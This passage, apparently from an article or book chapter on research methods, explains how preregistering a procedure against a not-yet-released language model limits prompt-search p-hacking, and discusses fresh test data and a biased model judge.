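This protection disappears when a language model produces the data. Suppose a researcher wants a model to read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less after a treatment. The model is already available, so the researcher can privately try many prompts, keep one that gives the desired answer, and then preregister it. Anyone who reruns that prompt on the same model will probably get a similar answer, which makes the finding look reliable.

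Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, then registers it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 scientific reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. They assumed that people had written all of the reviews, since public language models weren't yet widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries to pick the day on which the person had eaten fewer calories. No treatment had taken place between the two days. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies.

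They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the review task and 32 of 44 failed on the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the last model before registration failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after it.

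The diary task's threshold of 53% was low. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and a conventional significance test would require 59. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings (24%) crossed the threshold. Settings that crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, hardly more than the overall rate, so most of these hacks look like lucky results that didn't repeat. Testing on a new model removed the advantage of having searched, but a researcher who treated 53% as a discovery would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

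The protection was weaker against a cunning researcher who registered the combination that looked most promising, but at least 60% of hacks still failed. When the eligible models all came from one company, the figure was at least 50%, based on few cases. Real effects survived, in that the next model detected a true difference built into diary samples about as often as a second run of the same model did.

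The main drawback is the wait. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model. Researchers also can't fix a flaw they discover after registering without weakening the commitment. Waiting for a better model isn't a substitute, because at least one combination could still hack four of the six models released after the registration.

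A researcher could get around the scheme by privately registering many versions and publishing the one that works. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or making every registration public after a set period. A new model helps only if the data are the model's own outputs. If an agent finds a chance pattern in an existing survey, the next model will find the same pattern when it runs the same analysis.

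A company can apply the same principle to its weekly reports without a registry by deciding, before the pipeline writes any drafts, which facts every report must include.

### Testing the winner on fresh data

New data can correct for a chance pattern in old data. In the example of one draft scored 16 times, a seventeenth score that the pipeline had to report would on average equal the draft's true quality, which is zero, so the reader wouldn't need to know about the other 16. A test set in machine learning serves the same purpose if researchers use it only once.

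New data can be expensive or impossible to get. A researcher who can't collect more has to set aside some of the existing data at the start, which weakens the final test. Reserving half of a survey for that test makes the test's margin of error about 41% larger than it would be with the whole survey. Someone studying financial crises may have to wait decades for a new one.

Fresh data remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of a judge's consistent preference. In the earlier example of a judge that likes cheerful reports, the winner of 16 drafts was 1.02 standard deviations above a typical draft in both quality and cheerfulness. If the same judge scored the winner again, the new score would average 2.04, because the judge would again reward the cheerfulness. The final test has to measure something that the judge's taste can't affect, such as whether the release came out on the promised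 date.

A fresh test can also become one more attempt in a larger search. Suppose a company looks for an effect that doesn't exist, tests its best finding on new data at the usual 5% level, and starts over with another finding if that one fails. It has about an even chance of getting a finding through a properly conducted final test within 14 rounds. Readers who see only that finding and its single test can't correct for the other rounds. To do so, they would need a record of every round, kept by someone who can't delete the failures.
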